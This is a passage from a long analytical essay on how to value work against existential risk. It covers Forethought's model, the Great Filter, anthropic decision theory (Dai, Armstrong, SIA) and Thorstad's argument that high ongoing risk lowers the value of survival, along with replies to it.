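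Even with these spirals, a civilisation's fate may still be open when it reaches our stage. It may not have entered a spiral yet, and whether it does could depend on chance or effort. Moorhouse found that a distribution with large peaks at both ends required somewhat contrived assumptions. If a good future requires many independent things to go right, most civilisations will fail to achieve one, and the distribution will have no matching peak near certainty.

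### Learning which civilisation is ours

We know more about our civilisation than about a randomly chosen one. To use that knowledge, Forethought imagines many copies of today's human civilisation that differ in ways nobody would notice, and asks what share of those that survive would flourish. All the copies have the same lasting features, so those features don't contribute to the variation in outcomes. This may make our prospects look either more settled or more open.

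In the mixture where 85% of civilisations are doomed, 5% are bound to succeed and 10% have an even chance, the expected marginal effect is 0.025. It would fall to zero if we learned that our civilisation's fate was fixed, and rise to 0.25 if we learned that ours had an even chance. Weaker evidence would change it less. If we noticed something about ourselves that was five times as common among civilisations with an even chance as among the others, the probability that ours was one of them would rise from 10% to 36%, and the expected effect would rise to about 0.089. That is almost the same as if every civilisation had a 10% chance of success.

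Moorhouse thinks human civilisation's future looks more open than it might have. Our civilisation isn't obviously heading for a narrow-minded world government or a complete collapse of cooperation, but it also isn't a cautious, reflective civilisation that clearly has its affairs in order. So Moorhouse guesses that the share of civilisations like ours that flourish is somewhat less extreme than the share among all civilisations, though still most likely close to zero.

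Appearances are better evidence about some dangers than about others. If survival depends mainly on politics, visible disagreement is a reasonable sign that a civilisation could either survive or fail, though it can mislead when whoever has the deciding say keeps their position private. But if survival depends on a hidden fact, such as how easy it is to make some undiscovered weapon, a doomed civilisation's future could look as uncertain as any other's until somebody makes the discovery.

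### An early filter and a late one

The following calculation uses invented numbers to apply Forethought's model to the Great Filter, which Forethought does not do. Suppose you think the filter is equally likely to be late, leaving us a one-in-a-million chance of success, or early, leaving us a 50% chance.

| Case | Probability of the case | Chance of success, *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) | Contribution to the expected effect |
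|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late filter | 50% | one in a million | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Early filter | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The possibility that the filter is early accounts for more than 99.99% of the expected marginal effect. The overall chance of success is about 25%, and if we knew that every civilisation had that chance, the effect would be 0.1875. Not knowing where the filter lies therefore reduces the effect by a third. A 50% probability of almost certain doom only halves the value of effort, compared with being sure that the filter is early.

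A person who accepts these numbers should choose projects mainly by how well they would work if the filter were early. A project designed for the late-filter case would have to move the log-odds about 250,000 times as far to be worth as much. This difference is a reason to plan for an early filter, but it isn't evidence that the filter is early. Similarly, people fit smoke alarms to help them survive some fires, even if they think others would kill them whatever they did.

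One objection is that this reasoning favours any hopeful story that nobody can disprove. If the probability of an early filter were only one in 1,000, the early-filter case would still account for 99.6% of the expected effect. But the total effect would be about 0.00025, a thousandth of what it would be if the filter were certainly early. The early-filter case would still be the one to plan for, but whether the work is worth doing depends on the total. The arguments for an early filter make it much more than a bare possibility, so the total is not that small unless we accept something like the self-indication assumption.

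One in a million is probably too pessimistic for the late-filter case, since a civilisation can survive without expanding. If a late filter left us a 10% chance of surviving, that case would account for about a quarter of the expected effect. The calculation also covers one civilisation at a time and does not include how many others face the same choice in each case.

### When effort moves the odds unequally

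All these results assume that control is unrelated to *p*. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives an example of how averages can mislead when two quantities are related. A coin toss decides which of two puzzles you get. One pays $1,000, but you have less than one chance in 1,000 of solving it in an hour. The other pays $1, and you will almost certainly solve it. Multiplying the average prize (about $500) by the average chance of solving the puzzle (about one half) gives about $250. The expected reward is actually less than $1, because the $1,000 prize comes only with the puzzle you will almost certainly fail to solve.

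Multiplying average control by average openness can be wrong in the same way. If the response curve is a straight line, control is higher exactly where *p*(1 − *p*) is lower, and the spread between civilisations makes no difference to the value of effort.

Control may also be higher where the chance of success is low because hardly anyone has tried. If the same work moved the log-odds ten times as far in the civilisations with a 1.1% chance as in those with a 90% chance, the average effect across the mixture would rise from 0.019 to about 0.11. That is more than the 0.09 for a uniform 10% chance with ordinary control.

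But neglect can be a sign that effort achieves little. A reader who had studied adaptation to extreme heat said in a comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that they had found no organisation working on it, and so nowhere to send money. If the unpromising civilisations in that mixture had no control over their fate, the average effect would be 0.009, about half the original 0.019. Most of the remaining value would then depend on whether ours was one of the promising civilisations.

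People may also have little control over an outcome that is still uncertain. A civilisation might have an even chance of survival because survival depends on whether a particular volcano erupts before the civilisation is ready. Forethought acknowledges that control varies enormously between problems, and between different pieces of work on the same problem. The model can show how uncertainty about *p* changes the value of a given push, but people have to estimate the size of the push separately.

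### Fixed at what level of effort?

The model's most pessimistic result is that effort achieves nothing when some civilisations are certain to succeed and the rest are certain to fail. This result depends on what "certain" means. The Global Priorities Project's threshold model gives a very different answer because it assumes that people succeed once their total effort reaches an unknown level of difficulty.

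Suppose that difficulty varies between civilisations over ten orders of magnitude, with equal numbers of civilisations in each, and that every civilisation makes ten times the effort that the easiest problem requires. A tenth will succeed and the rest will fail. Luck plays no part, so anyone who knew how difficult each civilisation's problem was and how hard it would try could predict every outcome. If every civilisation doubled its effort, 13% would succeed instead of 10%, which is 30,000 more successes per million, even though effort is useless here on the log-odds model.

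The models disagree about whether more effort can help a civilisation that is certain to fail. In the log-odds model, its log-odds of success are minus infinity, and no finite increase can change them. In the threshold model, it is certain to fail only at the level of effort that people are going to make, and more effort can turn failure into success. We therefore need to know both whether a civilisation's fate is fixed and whether it would fail *however hard it tried*. Counting failures at the usual level of effort can't settle the second question.

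Neither model is quite right for survival. The Global Priorities Project concedes that real effort varies in quality and that people can be lucky or unlucky, so a sharp threshold is a simplification. The log-odds model is also a simplification, because a year of work need not move the log-odds equally far in every civilisation. The threshold model seems better for a danger that people can remove permanently, such as a disease that the right vaccine could eliminate. The log-odds model seems better when many small events affect the outcome.

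### What kind of chance this is

Some people object that it makes no sense to be uncertain about a probability. Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of survival should accept the same bet on it in all three of the 10% cases, so for a single bet the two layers of uncertainty reduce to one number.

Differences between civilisations and chance within them can produce the same probability of failure, but they have different implications for whether effort can help. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. Even odds are fair for a bet on the next toss of either coin, but adding a little weight to one side can make heads more likely only for the fair coin. Someone who wants to change the result therefore needs to know more than the probability of heads.

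Unlike a coin toss, a civilisation cannot be repeated to see how often it succeeds. The laws of physics might even fix every outcome. In that case, *p* would be 0 or 1 for every civilisation, and the model would imply that no effort ever makes a difference. It would also imply that wearing a seat belt makes no difference, since the laws would fix which drivers crash. This conclusion is absurd for much the same reason as the Idle Argument is.

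So *p* has to be the chance of success given a description that leaves some details out. In Forethought's version, the description includes everything we could notice about our civilisation, and only unnoticeable details vary from copy to copy. That is reasonable, but other descriptions would give other answers. If the copies could also have different leaders or scientific discoveries, more of their outcomes might vary. A sensible rule is to hold fixed the lasting features that effort couldn't change and vary the rest. But to follow this rule, we must already have some idea of what effort could change, which is part of what we wanted to learn from the model.

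*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* also argues that even if there is an underlying chance of catastrophe, evidence may be unable to determine it. The post contrasts AI with asteroids. Measurements of an asteroid's orbit eventually lead everyone with a reasonable theory to much the same estimate of the risk. But another year without an AI catastrophe fits both the theory that catastrophe is coming and the theory that it isn't, so people who started with different estimates have no reason to converge.

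New evidence may even increase their disagreement. If an AI system found many unknown software flaws, one person might conclude that its abilities were outrunning human control, while another might see a warning that would lead governments to act. The post concludes only that the evidence allows a range of answers, not that every estimate is equally good.

This argument is weaker for dangers that already exist, such as nuclear war, because the years without one are evidence against the highest estimates of the risk. For technologies that nobody has built, the post is largely right, and a figure such as Forethought's 60% is one person's judgement rather than a measurement. But the same lack of evidence makes the extreme pessimistic view hard to defend. Concluding from the log-odds model that effort is almost worthless requires near certainty that the outcome is fixed, and evidence too weak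 to estimate *p* precisely can't justify that.

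## Choosing as one of many similar civilisations

If a strong filter lies ahead, a great many civilisations have probably been in our position, each deciding whether to work on its own survival. The calculation that made a late filter almost irrelevant included only one civilisation's effort, which achieves almost nothing when the chance of survival is one in a million. A million civilisations making the same effort might achieve something between them.

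### Two coin tosses

In *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010), Wei Dai disputed Hanson and Bostrom's view that evidence for a late filter is bad news. Dai's two thought experiments involve Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices.

In the first, Omega will toss a fair coin and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. The toss can happen in one minute or in five years, and you would prefer five years because everyone then gets at least that long. But your future self makes the choice, on the day before the five years are up, and Omega acts now on its prediction of that choice. By then you have already lived through nearly all of the five years, and the early toss looks safe, because anyone still alive to choose it must have survived it. Dai thinks your future self should choose the late toss anyway, since choosing the early one would betray what you wanted five years before.

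In the second, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system a million years ago, predicted whether you would press a certain button, and tossed a coin. If it landed tails, Omega did nothing. If it landed heads and Omega predicted that you would press, the device destroys Earth just after you do. If it landed heads and Omega predicted that you would refuse, the device destroyed Earth a million years ago. Because you are alive, refusing looks safe and pressing looks like a 50% risk of death. Dai would still press, because if the coin lands heads, a policy of refusing wipes out all of human history, while a policy of pressing wipes out only what comes after the button.

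Dai concluded that if we would choose a late filter over an early one, it makes no sense to call a late filter bad news.

### Bad news and bad choices

Hanson replied in the comments that late filters are indeed good from a "God-view", but discouraging to people who know they have already passed the early ones. He called himself "stuck in ordinary decision theory, with less than universal values". He wanted information he could use to help himself and his descendants, given what he already knew. Dai then conceded that he didn't really know why we call anything good or bad news, and that he might have been wrong.

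Another commenter explained where the argument goes wrong. Other things being equal, a late toss is better than an early one, but an early toss that has already come up tails is better than a late one that could go either way. News can also be bad when nobody has chosen badly. Learning that you have a brain tumour is bad news, even though it shows you were right to see a doctor about your headaches. Hanson is therefore right about the news. Dai's scenarios show where it would be best to put the filter, but we can't choose where it is.

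Dai's argument about what to do doesn't depend on Omega. Dai applies updateless decision theory, in which you think of yourself as acting in every universe that contains a copy of you with the same preferences, memories and experiences, and ask how you want all those universes to turn out. Work against late disasters helps universes with a late filter and wastes resources in universes with only an early one. Copies of us are more common where the filter is late, so Dai thinks the work can be worthwhile overall. Hanson had already reached the same advice by using the self-indication assumption (SIA) to conclude that a late filter is probable.

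### Adding up the effects

To compare the two routes with invented numbers, suppose again that the filter is equally likely to be early, leaving a 50% chance of success, or late, leaving a one-in-a-million chance. This time, the early-filter world holds one civilisation at our stage and the late-filter world holds a million. As before, a small push by one civilisation has an effect proportional to 0.25 in the early-filter world and about 0.000001 in the late-filter world. If all million civilisations in the late-filter world push, their effects add up to about 1.

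| What one counts | Early-filter world | Late-filter world | Weight of late to early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our own effect, with even odds | 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.000001 | 1 to 250,000 |
| Every civilisation's effect, with even odds | 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.5 × 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Our own effect, with SIA's odds | 0.000001 × 0.25 | almost 1 × 0.000001 | 4 to 1 |
| Every civilisation's effect, with SIA's odds | 0.000001 × 0.25 | almost 1 × 1 | 4,000,000 to 1 |

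Counting every civilisation's effect makes the late-filter world matter again. Using SIA and counting only our own effect gives the same ratio, because SIA multiplies the probability of the late-filter world by a million instead of multiplying the effect. Using SIA and also counting every civilisation's effect would count the million civilisations twice.

The ratio of 4 to 1 is moderate because the total effect in a world with *N* civilisations, *N* × *p*(1 − *p*), can't exceed the expected number of successes, *N* × *p*. If success means visible expansion, the absence of visible alien civilisations suggests that this number is not much more than one, wherever the filter lies.

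### Why counting twice is a mistake

The Sleeping Beauty problem shows how double counting leads to losses. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after using a drug to erase her memory of Monday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) adds a bet in which Beauty can buy a coupon at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

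Suppose she cares about her total winnings. At a price of *x* pounds, she loses *x* after heads and gains 2(1 − *x*) after tails, because she buys twice. If she thinks heads and tails are equally likely, she should pay up to 67p. If she uses SIA, which gives tails a probability of two thirds, and counts only the coupon in front of her, her limit is also 67p.

If she uses SIA's two thirds and also counts both purchases, her limit rises to 80p, so she would buy at 75p. She would then lose 75p after heads and gain only 50p after tails, an average loss of 12.5p per experiment. The civilisations in the bottom row of the table make the same mistake on a larger scale.

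### Where the decision theories differ

A causal reasoner ignores the other civilisations' efforts, since nothing we do affects them. An evidential reasoner counts their successes as part of the value of our choice, if similar civilisations would choose as we do. Dai's updateless approach gives a similar answer.

Armstrong designed anthropic decision theory to handle such cases without deciding which probability is correct. Agents who follow it look for others whose decisions they can treat as linked to their own, then choose the option with the best expected result across all the linked decisions. They use the ordinary probability of each world, unadjusted for the number of observers. A link must be self-confirming, meaning that agents who believe in it make it true. Two identical agents who assume they will choose alike do choose alike. If they assume they will choose differently, they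 still reason identically and choose alike, so their assumption turns out to be false.

The answer also depends on what these agents care about. Under Armstrong's theory, a selfish presumptuous philosopher should bet on the larger universe only at even odds. One who cares about everyone's total welfare should bet on it at enormous odds, because in the larger universe all the philosopher's counterparts win too. Neither has to believe that the larger universe is more probable. Similarly, a late filter can deserve great weight in a decision even if it isn't likely.

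Causal reasoners can sometimes get the same results by changing their beliefs about which agent they are. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone, and a second box holds a sure $1,000. A causal reasoner normally takes both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. But the predictor may work by simulating you, in which case you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you think there is a 50% chance that you are, taking only the closed box is worth $499,500 more on average than taking both, because the simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box.

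Cooper and colleagues prove that this approach extends to many other problems. As long as the other agents' behaviour depends smoothly on yours, causal decision theory with beliefs much like SIA's allows the policy you would have wanted to commit to beforehand. If their behaviour jumps as yours changes, no reasonable rule for such beliefs always works. The match between the two middle rows of the table is therefore more than a coincidence, though it does not hold in every problem.

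### Copies multiply the costs too

Every civilisation that works on its survival gives up something else, such as helping people who are alive now. In the illustration, an average of about 500,000 civilisations make the effort, with an expected total effect of 0.625. That is about 1.25 millionths per civilisation, compared with 0.125 in the calculation without copies. Choosing for everyone makes the late-filter world important, but it also makes the work look 100,000 times less valuable relative to immediate help. Dai mentions that devoting resources to late filters has a downside in early-filter universes, but those resources have other uses in late-filter universes too.

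The loss is so large only because success is defined as visible expansion. If civilisations in the late-filter world had a 10% chance of surviving on their home planets without visibly expanding, the average effect would be about 0.09 per civilisation, nearly as high as before. Someone who mainly values what happens on a civilisation's own planet therefore has little reason to be discouraged.

Brian Tomasik's *Ranking Explanations of the Fermi Paradox* reaches a similar conclusion about immediate help. Tomasik mainly aims to reduce suffering and expects space colonisation to increase it, so for him influencing the future means preventing suffering there. He started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a late filter, but the SIA-style rule he first used made a late filter about 100,000 times as probable as an early one. He still advised acting as if the filter were early, because far more beings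 would then be at stake.

In 2015 Tomasik adopted Armstrong's theory instead. He reasoned that your total influence on the far future depends roughly on how much space is colonised from planets that contain copies of you. A late filter means more copies with less influence each, so the total may not change. But it also means more copies who could help the people and animals around them, which strengthens the case for immediate work. Tomasik still thinks work on the far future could be much more valuable.

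Tomasik also asks how rare civilisations are in the worlds that matter most for our decisions. If they are extremely rare, most of space stays empty and our copies control little of it. Once they are common enough to fill space, making them more common doesn't increase the space our copies control, because civilisations only take territory from one another. Because he thinks civilisations are probably rare even before considering this argument, he recommends acting as if planets like Earth are rare but not extremely rare.

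### What happens if someone else fills the space

Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) estimates the extent of this competition for space. If moral value depends on the total good in the universe, as Finnveden assumes, SIA and Armstrong's theory recommend the same actions here, and both give more weight to worlds where civilisations are common. But Finnveden estimates that colonists from about 17 million billion planets could have reached us by now, and none have, which limits how common civilisations can be. Combining the two considerations gives a median estimate of about one expanding civilisation per 26 million billion planets.

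Finnveden then simulated civilisations spreading at 80% of the speed of light. On average, Earth's descendants were the first to arrive in only 5% of the space they could reach. If humanity had never expanded into space, other civilisations would eventually have taken 64% of that space, and the other 36% would have stayed empty. The 64% figure ranged from 49% to 81% under different assumptions.

Preventing extinction is less valuable if other civilisations would use the space well in our absence. If they would do as much good with it as we would, preventing extinction has 36% of the value it would have if their use of the space had no value. The figure is about 70% if they would do half as much good, and 164% if they would do as much harm as we would do good. Improving what humanity does with its space keeps its full value in every case.

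Finnveden thinks this is some reason to favour improving the future over reducing extinction risks other than AI, if alien colonisation is good. He treats AI separately because an AI with the wrong goals would probably colonise space itself, so preventing that improves the future rather than making colonisation from Earth more likely. These adjustments are modest. Even with the 36% figure, preventing extinction loses less than two thirds of its value, and that figure depends on how good aliens are, which nobody knows.

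Finnveden's advice depends little on a late filter. He argues that the extra copies and the smaller influence of each roughly cancel out, so we should focus on whichever scenarios seemed most likely before we counted copies. He makes an exception for people who care only about humans and animals alive today. Their influence doesn't shrink much if humanity never leaves the solar system, so most of it comes from worlds where leaving is very unlikely.

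### Whether distant civilisations choose as we do

The million civilisations in the illustration would not be exact copies of ours. They might have different values, or reason so differently that we could infer nothing about their choices from our own. Armstrong accepts that links can fail in this way. On his account, the decisions of a selfish philosopher and an altruistic one are not linked, though both follow his theory, because they would choose differently even if they believed in the link.

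If only some of the million civilisations choose as we do, the late-filter world's total shrinks in proportion, while the early-filter world's total stays at our 0.25. The late-filter world therefore matters more only if over a quarter of them choose as we do. If 1% do, it matters a twenty-fifth as much as the early-filter world.

This objection is weaker in a much larger universe. There would be many regions like ours even if the filter were early, and only some of their civilisations would resemble us. If the same fraction resembles us under either filter, both totals fall by the same factor and the ratio stays at 4 to 1. Tomasik makes this point, although he thinks almost no inhabited planet contains a copy of any given person.

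However, the fraction might differ, and civilisations that resemble us might not have average prospects. Oesterheld notes in *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse* that a late filter favours some values over others. If war destroys most civilisations, the survivors will tend to be peaceful, and if avoiding the danger requires large-scale cooperation, they will tend to be good at it. If civilisations that reason like ours are also unusually quarrelsome, their combined effort may achieve less than average prospects would suggest.

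Whether SIA and Armstrong's theory agree also depends on how similar to ours a civilisation must be to count. A comment on Finnveden's post compares two hypotheses. On the first, Earth is certain to have life and no other planet has any. On the second, every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA favours the first by two to one, because it makes our existence certain. For someone who cares about total welfare, Armstrong's theory favours the second, because it implies far more agents who reason as we do.

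Another objection, from a commenter on Dai's post, is that whether a filter is late may depend on a general fact about technology, such as whether every advanced civilisation stumbles on some fatal invention. That fact would be the same everywhere, so we could not exist in both kinds of universe. This is a good objection to Dai's wording, but the table doesn't depend on both worlds existing. Beauty also has to weigh both possibilities before she buys, even though her coin lands only one way.

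### Correlation without causation

Causal decision theorists object that even if a million civilisations choose as we do, our choice doesn't cause theirs. The philosopher David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of recommending an irrational policy of "managing the news", in which people choose acts for what they indicate rather than what they achieve. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about the theory but wrong to base the charge on Newcomb's problem, where some rival theories give the same verdict. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, argues that Newcomb cases support the causal theory while other examples support the evidential one, so neither is right in every case.

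The charge is weaker here than against Almond's proposal to hide from other civilisations. Hiding would have been a sign of survival without helping anyone survive, whereas work to prevent a plague or a war reduces the danger in each civilisation that does it. The remaining dispute is whether we may credit our own choice with the lives that other civilisations save.

Causal reasoners who accept SIA can refuse that credit and still give the late-filter world four times the weight of the early-filter world. Those who reject SIA can use only the first row of the table, and should still plan for an early filter.

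## What survival is worth when risk is high

The calculations so far have assumed that success is won or lost only once. But a civilisation that survives this century still has to survive the next, and if the danger stays high, preventing a catastrophe now may only postpone it. Thorstad concludes that the higher the risk, the less we may gain by reducing it. He developed the argument in a 2022 working paper and in *High risk, low reward*, a later version for the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. He argues that even people who think future people matter and that we should maximise expected value have overestimated what survival is worth, and he doesn't dispute either premise.

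### A constant risk

The basic model comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, that every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, *r*, and that every catastrophe is extinction. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century. The chance of surviving the next *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

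*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999*v*.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. Our chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If we survive, we get this century's *v* plus a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, a total of *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, whatever the risk is. When the risk is high, cutting it by a tenth saves humanity more often, but the future it saves is shorter in the same proportion. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%.

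Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so it might be fairer to compare cuts of equal size in percentage points. This comparison is less favourable to the pessimist. A cut of *d* is worth *dv*/*r*, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 0.2% but only 0.005*v* when it is 20%.

A longer-lasting improvement also helps less than one might expect. Cutting the risk by a fraction *f* in every future century is worth *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. If the risk is 20% per century, a cut of a tenth is worth five ninths of *v*, and a cut of nine tenths is worth 45*v*.

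These are still large amounts of good. Cutting a 20% risk to 18% for one century is worth 0.1*v*, the equivalent of ten years of life for the whole world. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, but he disputes the claim that even minute reductions in risk are worth more than anything else we could do. On this model, cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size is worth a trillionth of *v*, which is less than one year of one person's life with eight billion people alive.

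### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people might live in them, or live better. *High risk, low reward* dismisses endless exponential growth as implausible and gives figures for three slower kinds of growth, in which the *n*th century is worth *n*, *n*² or *n*³ times *v*. Cubic growth might describe settlers spreading through space in every direction at a steady speed, since the volume they occupied would grow with the cube of time. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

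| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear (*n*) | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic (*n*²) | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
| Cubic (*n*³) | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

Growth makes survival more valuable at every level of risk, but it adds far more value when the risk is low. Under quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 20% should value the cut in risk about 11,000 times less than someone who puts it at 0.2%. Most of the extra value lies in distant centuries that humanity is unlikely to reach if the risk stays high. Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth would last, because demographers expect the world's population to shrink and because settlers would have to keep setting off in all directions for many centuries.

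### The time of perils

Hardly anyone who worries about existential risk expects a 20% risk in every century. A commenter on Thorstad's EA Forum summary of the paper pointed out that the estimates he cites, such as Ord's one in six, cover only the period up to 2100. Thorstad agreed that many pessimists expect the danger to pass, and said one lesson of the paper was that pessimists probably should expect this.

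The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined the same story on many planets. A species discovers science, quickly acquires the power to destroy itself, and either learns to limit that power or dies. Thorstad models this "time of perils" as *N* centuries with a high risk *r*, followed by a lower risk *r*₂ for ever. Once the perils are over, the future is worth *S* = *v*(1 − *r*₂)/*r*₂. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

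*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*.

The first part is the gain during the perilous centuries, which is at most *fv*. In the second part, *fr* is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries, and *S* is what we gain if we survive them all.

Suppose the perils last two centuries with a 20% risk in each, and we cut the first century's risk by a tenth. Our chance of reaching safety rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 1.6 percentage points. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, the safe future is worth 999*v* and the cut is worth about 16*v*. If the later risk is 0.01%, the cut is worth about 160*v*. (Thorstad's text gives 160 for the 0.1% case, but his formula and table give 16.)

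| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

Survival has high value only if the period of high risk is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to get through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

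If the perilous period is short, a higher risk today makes prevention more valuable, as common sense suggests. If it lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 16*v* when the present risk is 20% and about 2*v* when it is 2%. If the period lasts *N* centuries, the second part of the formula is largest when the risk is 1/*N*, which is 50% for two centuries and 5% for 20. Thorstad's argument therefore applies to a high risk that lasts. Someone who thinks the next two centuries are very dangerous and the rest will be safe can accept his mathematics and still give prevention a high priority.

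### Reasons to expect the danger to fall

Pessimists usually think the risk is high because new technology is destructive. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be even more powerful, which suggests that the risk will rise. He examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall instead.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad complains that neither explains how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Greater unity, for instance, would lead governments to care about everyone's safety instead of just their own citizens'. But several countries contain at least 5% of the world's population, so for them unity would multiply the number of people at stake by at most 20. Even if it also divided the risk by 20, a 20% risk would fall only to 1%, which would achieve little, as the top row of the table shows. Governments could also become more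 patient, but Thorstad expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

Economic growth is a more promising reason to expect risk to fall eventually. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Risk may rise for centuries but eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that the main dangers come from technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, whereas each country would prefer to let the others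 pay for the world's safety.

The third reason is space settlement, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets at once. But Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only one in 10,000 per century, so removing it entirely would hardly change a total risk of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would survive a hostile superintelligent machine or a plague designed to kill everyone.

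A commenter on Thorstad's Forum summary thought he underrated colonies, because Mars settlers would live behind airlocks and would probably hear about a plague on Earth before it reached them. If each colony founded another every century, there would be more than ten within four centuries, and few accidents could destroy them all. Thorstad agreed that colonies would help with many disasters but gave the counterexample of a virus that silently infects everyone before someone activates it. The commenter's argument is good for accidents but weaker for deliberate attacks, which could target every colony.

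Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that advanced AI ends the time of perils, perhaps by giving one body enough control to manage every other risk. Several of his critics consider this the strongest argument for the time of perils hypothesis. His paper therefore weakens the other arguments for the hypothesis without showing that it is false.

### How likely a safe future has to be

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that the time of perils doesn't have to be probable to matter. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever and a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* in the first case and about 16,000*v* in the second, so the expected value is about 160*v*.

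Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answered that critics can't simply assume the 1%. He imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. That would be terrible, but he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and nobody should plan around it. The time of perils also combines several strong claims: the risk is now 10% to 20%, it will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it will then stay low for millions of years. The last claim is especially demanding. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* calculates that even a risk of one in 100,000 per thousand years leaves only a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years.

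Thorstad also objects to using the same reply repeatedly. If defenders of the enormous value of survival accept a small probability that the risk will fall, another that the population will be huge and another that tiny chances deserve full weight, they have to multiply the three probabilities. Chappell responded in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that the carols were far less credible than the time of perils. He added that Thorstad had called the case for the time of perils "inconclusive" in his paper, which doesn't mean that the probability of a time of perils is negligible.

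Chappell is right about the logic. In the example, the safe future matters more than the dangerous one unless the chance of safety is below about six in a million. The time of perils also has far more support than the carols do. A commenter on Thorstad's Forum summary listed several ways the risk could fall, including cheap detection and sterilisation of pathogens, local production that could restart industry after a disaster, and treaties that machines could enforce for billions of years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure our long-term survival, which its author admitted was a subjective judgement.

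But Thorstad is right that stronger claims should get lower probabilities. Someone might give a 5% chance that risk later falls to 0.01% and a much smaller chance that it falls to one in a million. The 5% chance alone makes the cut worth about 8*v*, which is 80 times its value under constant risk but not astronomical.

Uncertainty about a constant risk doesn't help in the same way. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% for ever or 0.1% for ever. Cutting it by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* in both cases. But multiplying the average reduction in risk (about one percentage point) by the average value of surviving this century (about 500*v*) gives about 5*v*, which is 50 times too much. A commenter warned against this mistake, which combines the large reduction available in a dangerous world with the long future of a safe one. The value is large only if there is some chance that the *same* world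 is dangerous now and safe later.

For a similar reason, reducing one danger is worth less if others remain. In the Forum discussion of *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), one of Thorstad's critics pointed to asteroid monitoring, whose effects are unusually predictable. Another participant replied that if AI is likely to transform or end civilisation within a few decades, asteroid telescopes may be useful only until then. Their long-term value then depends on people surviving the danger from AI.

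### A steady danger or a single passage

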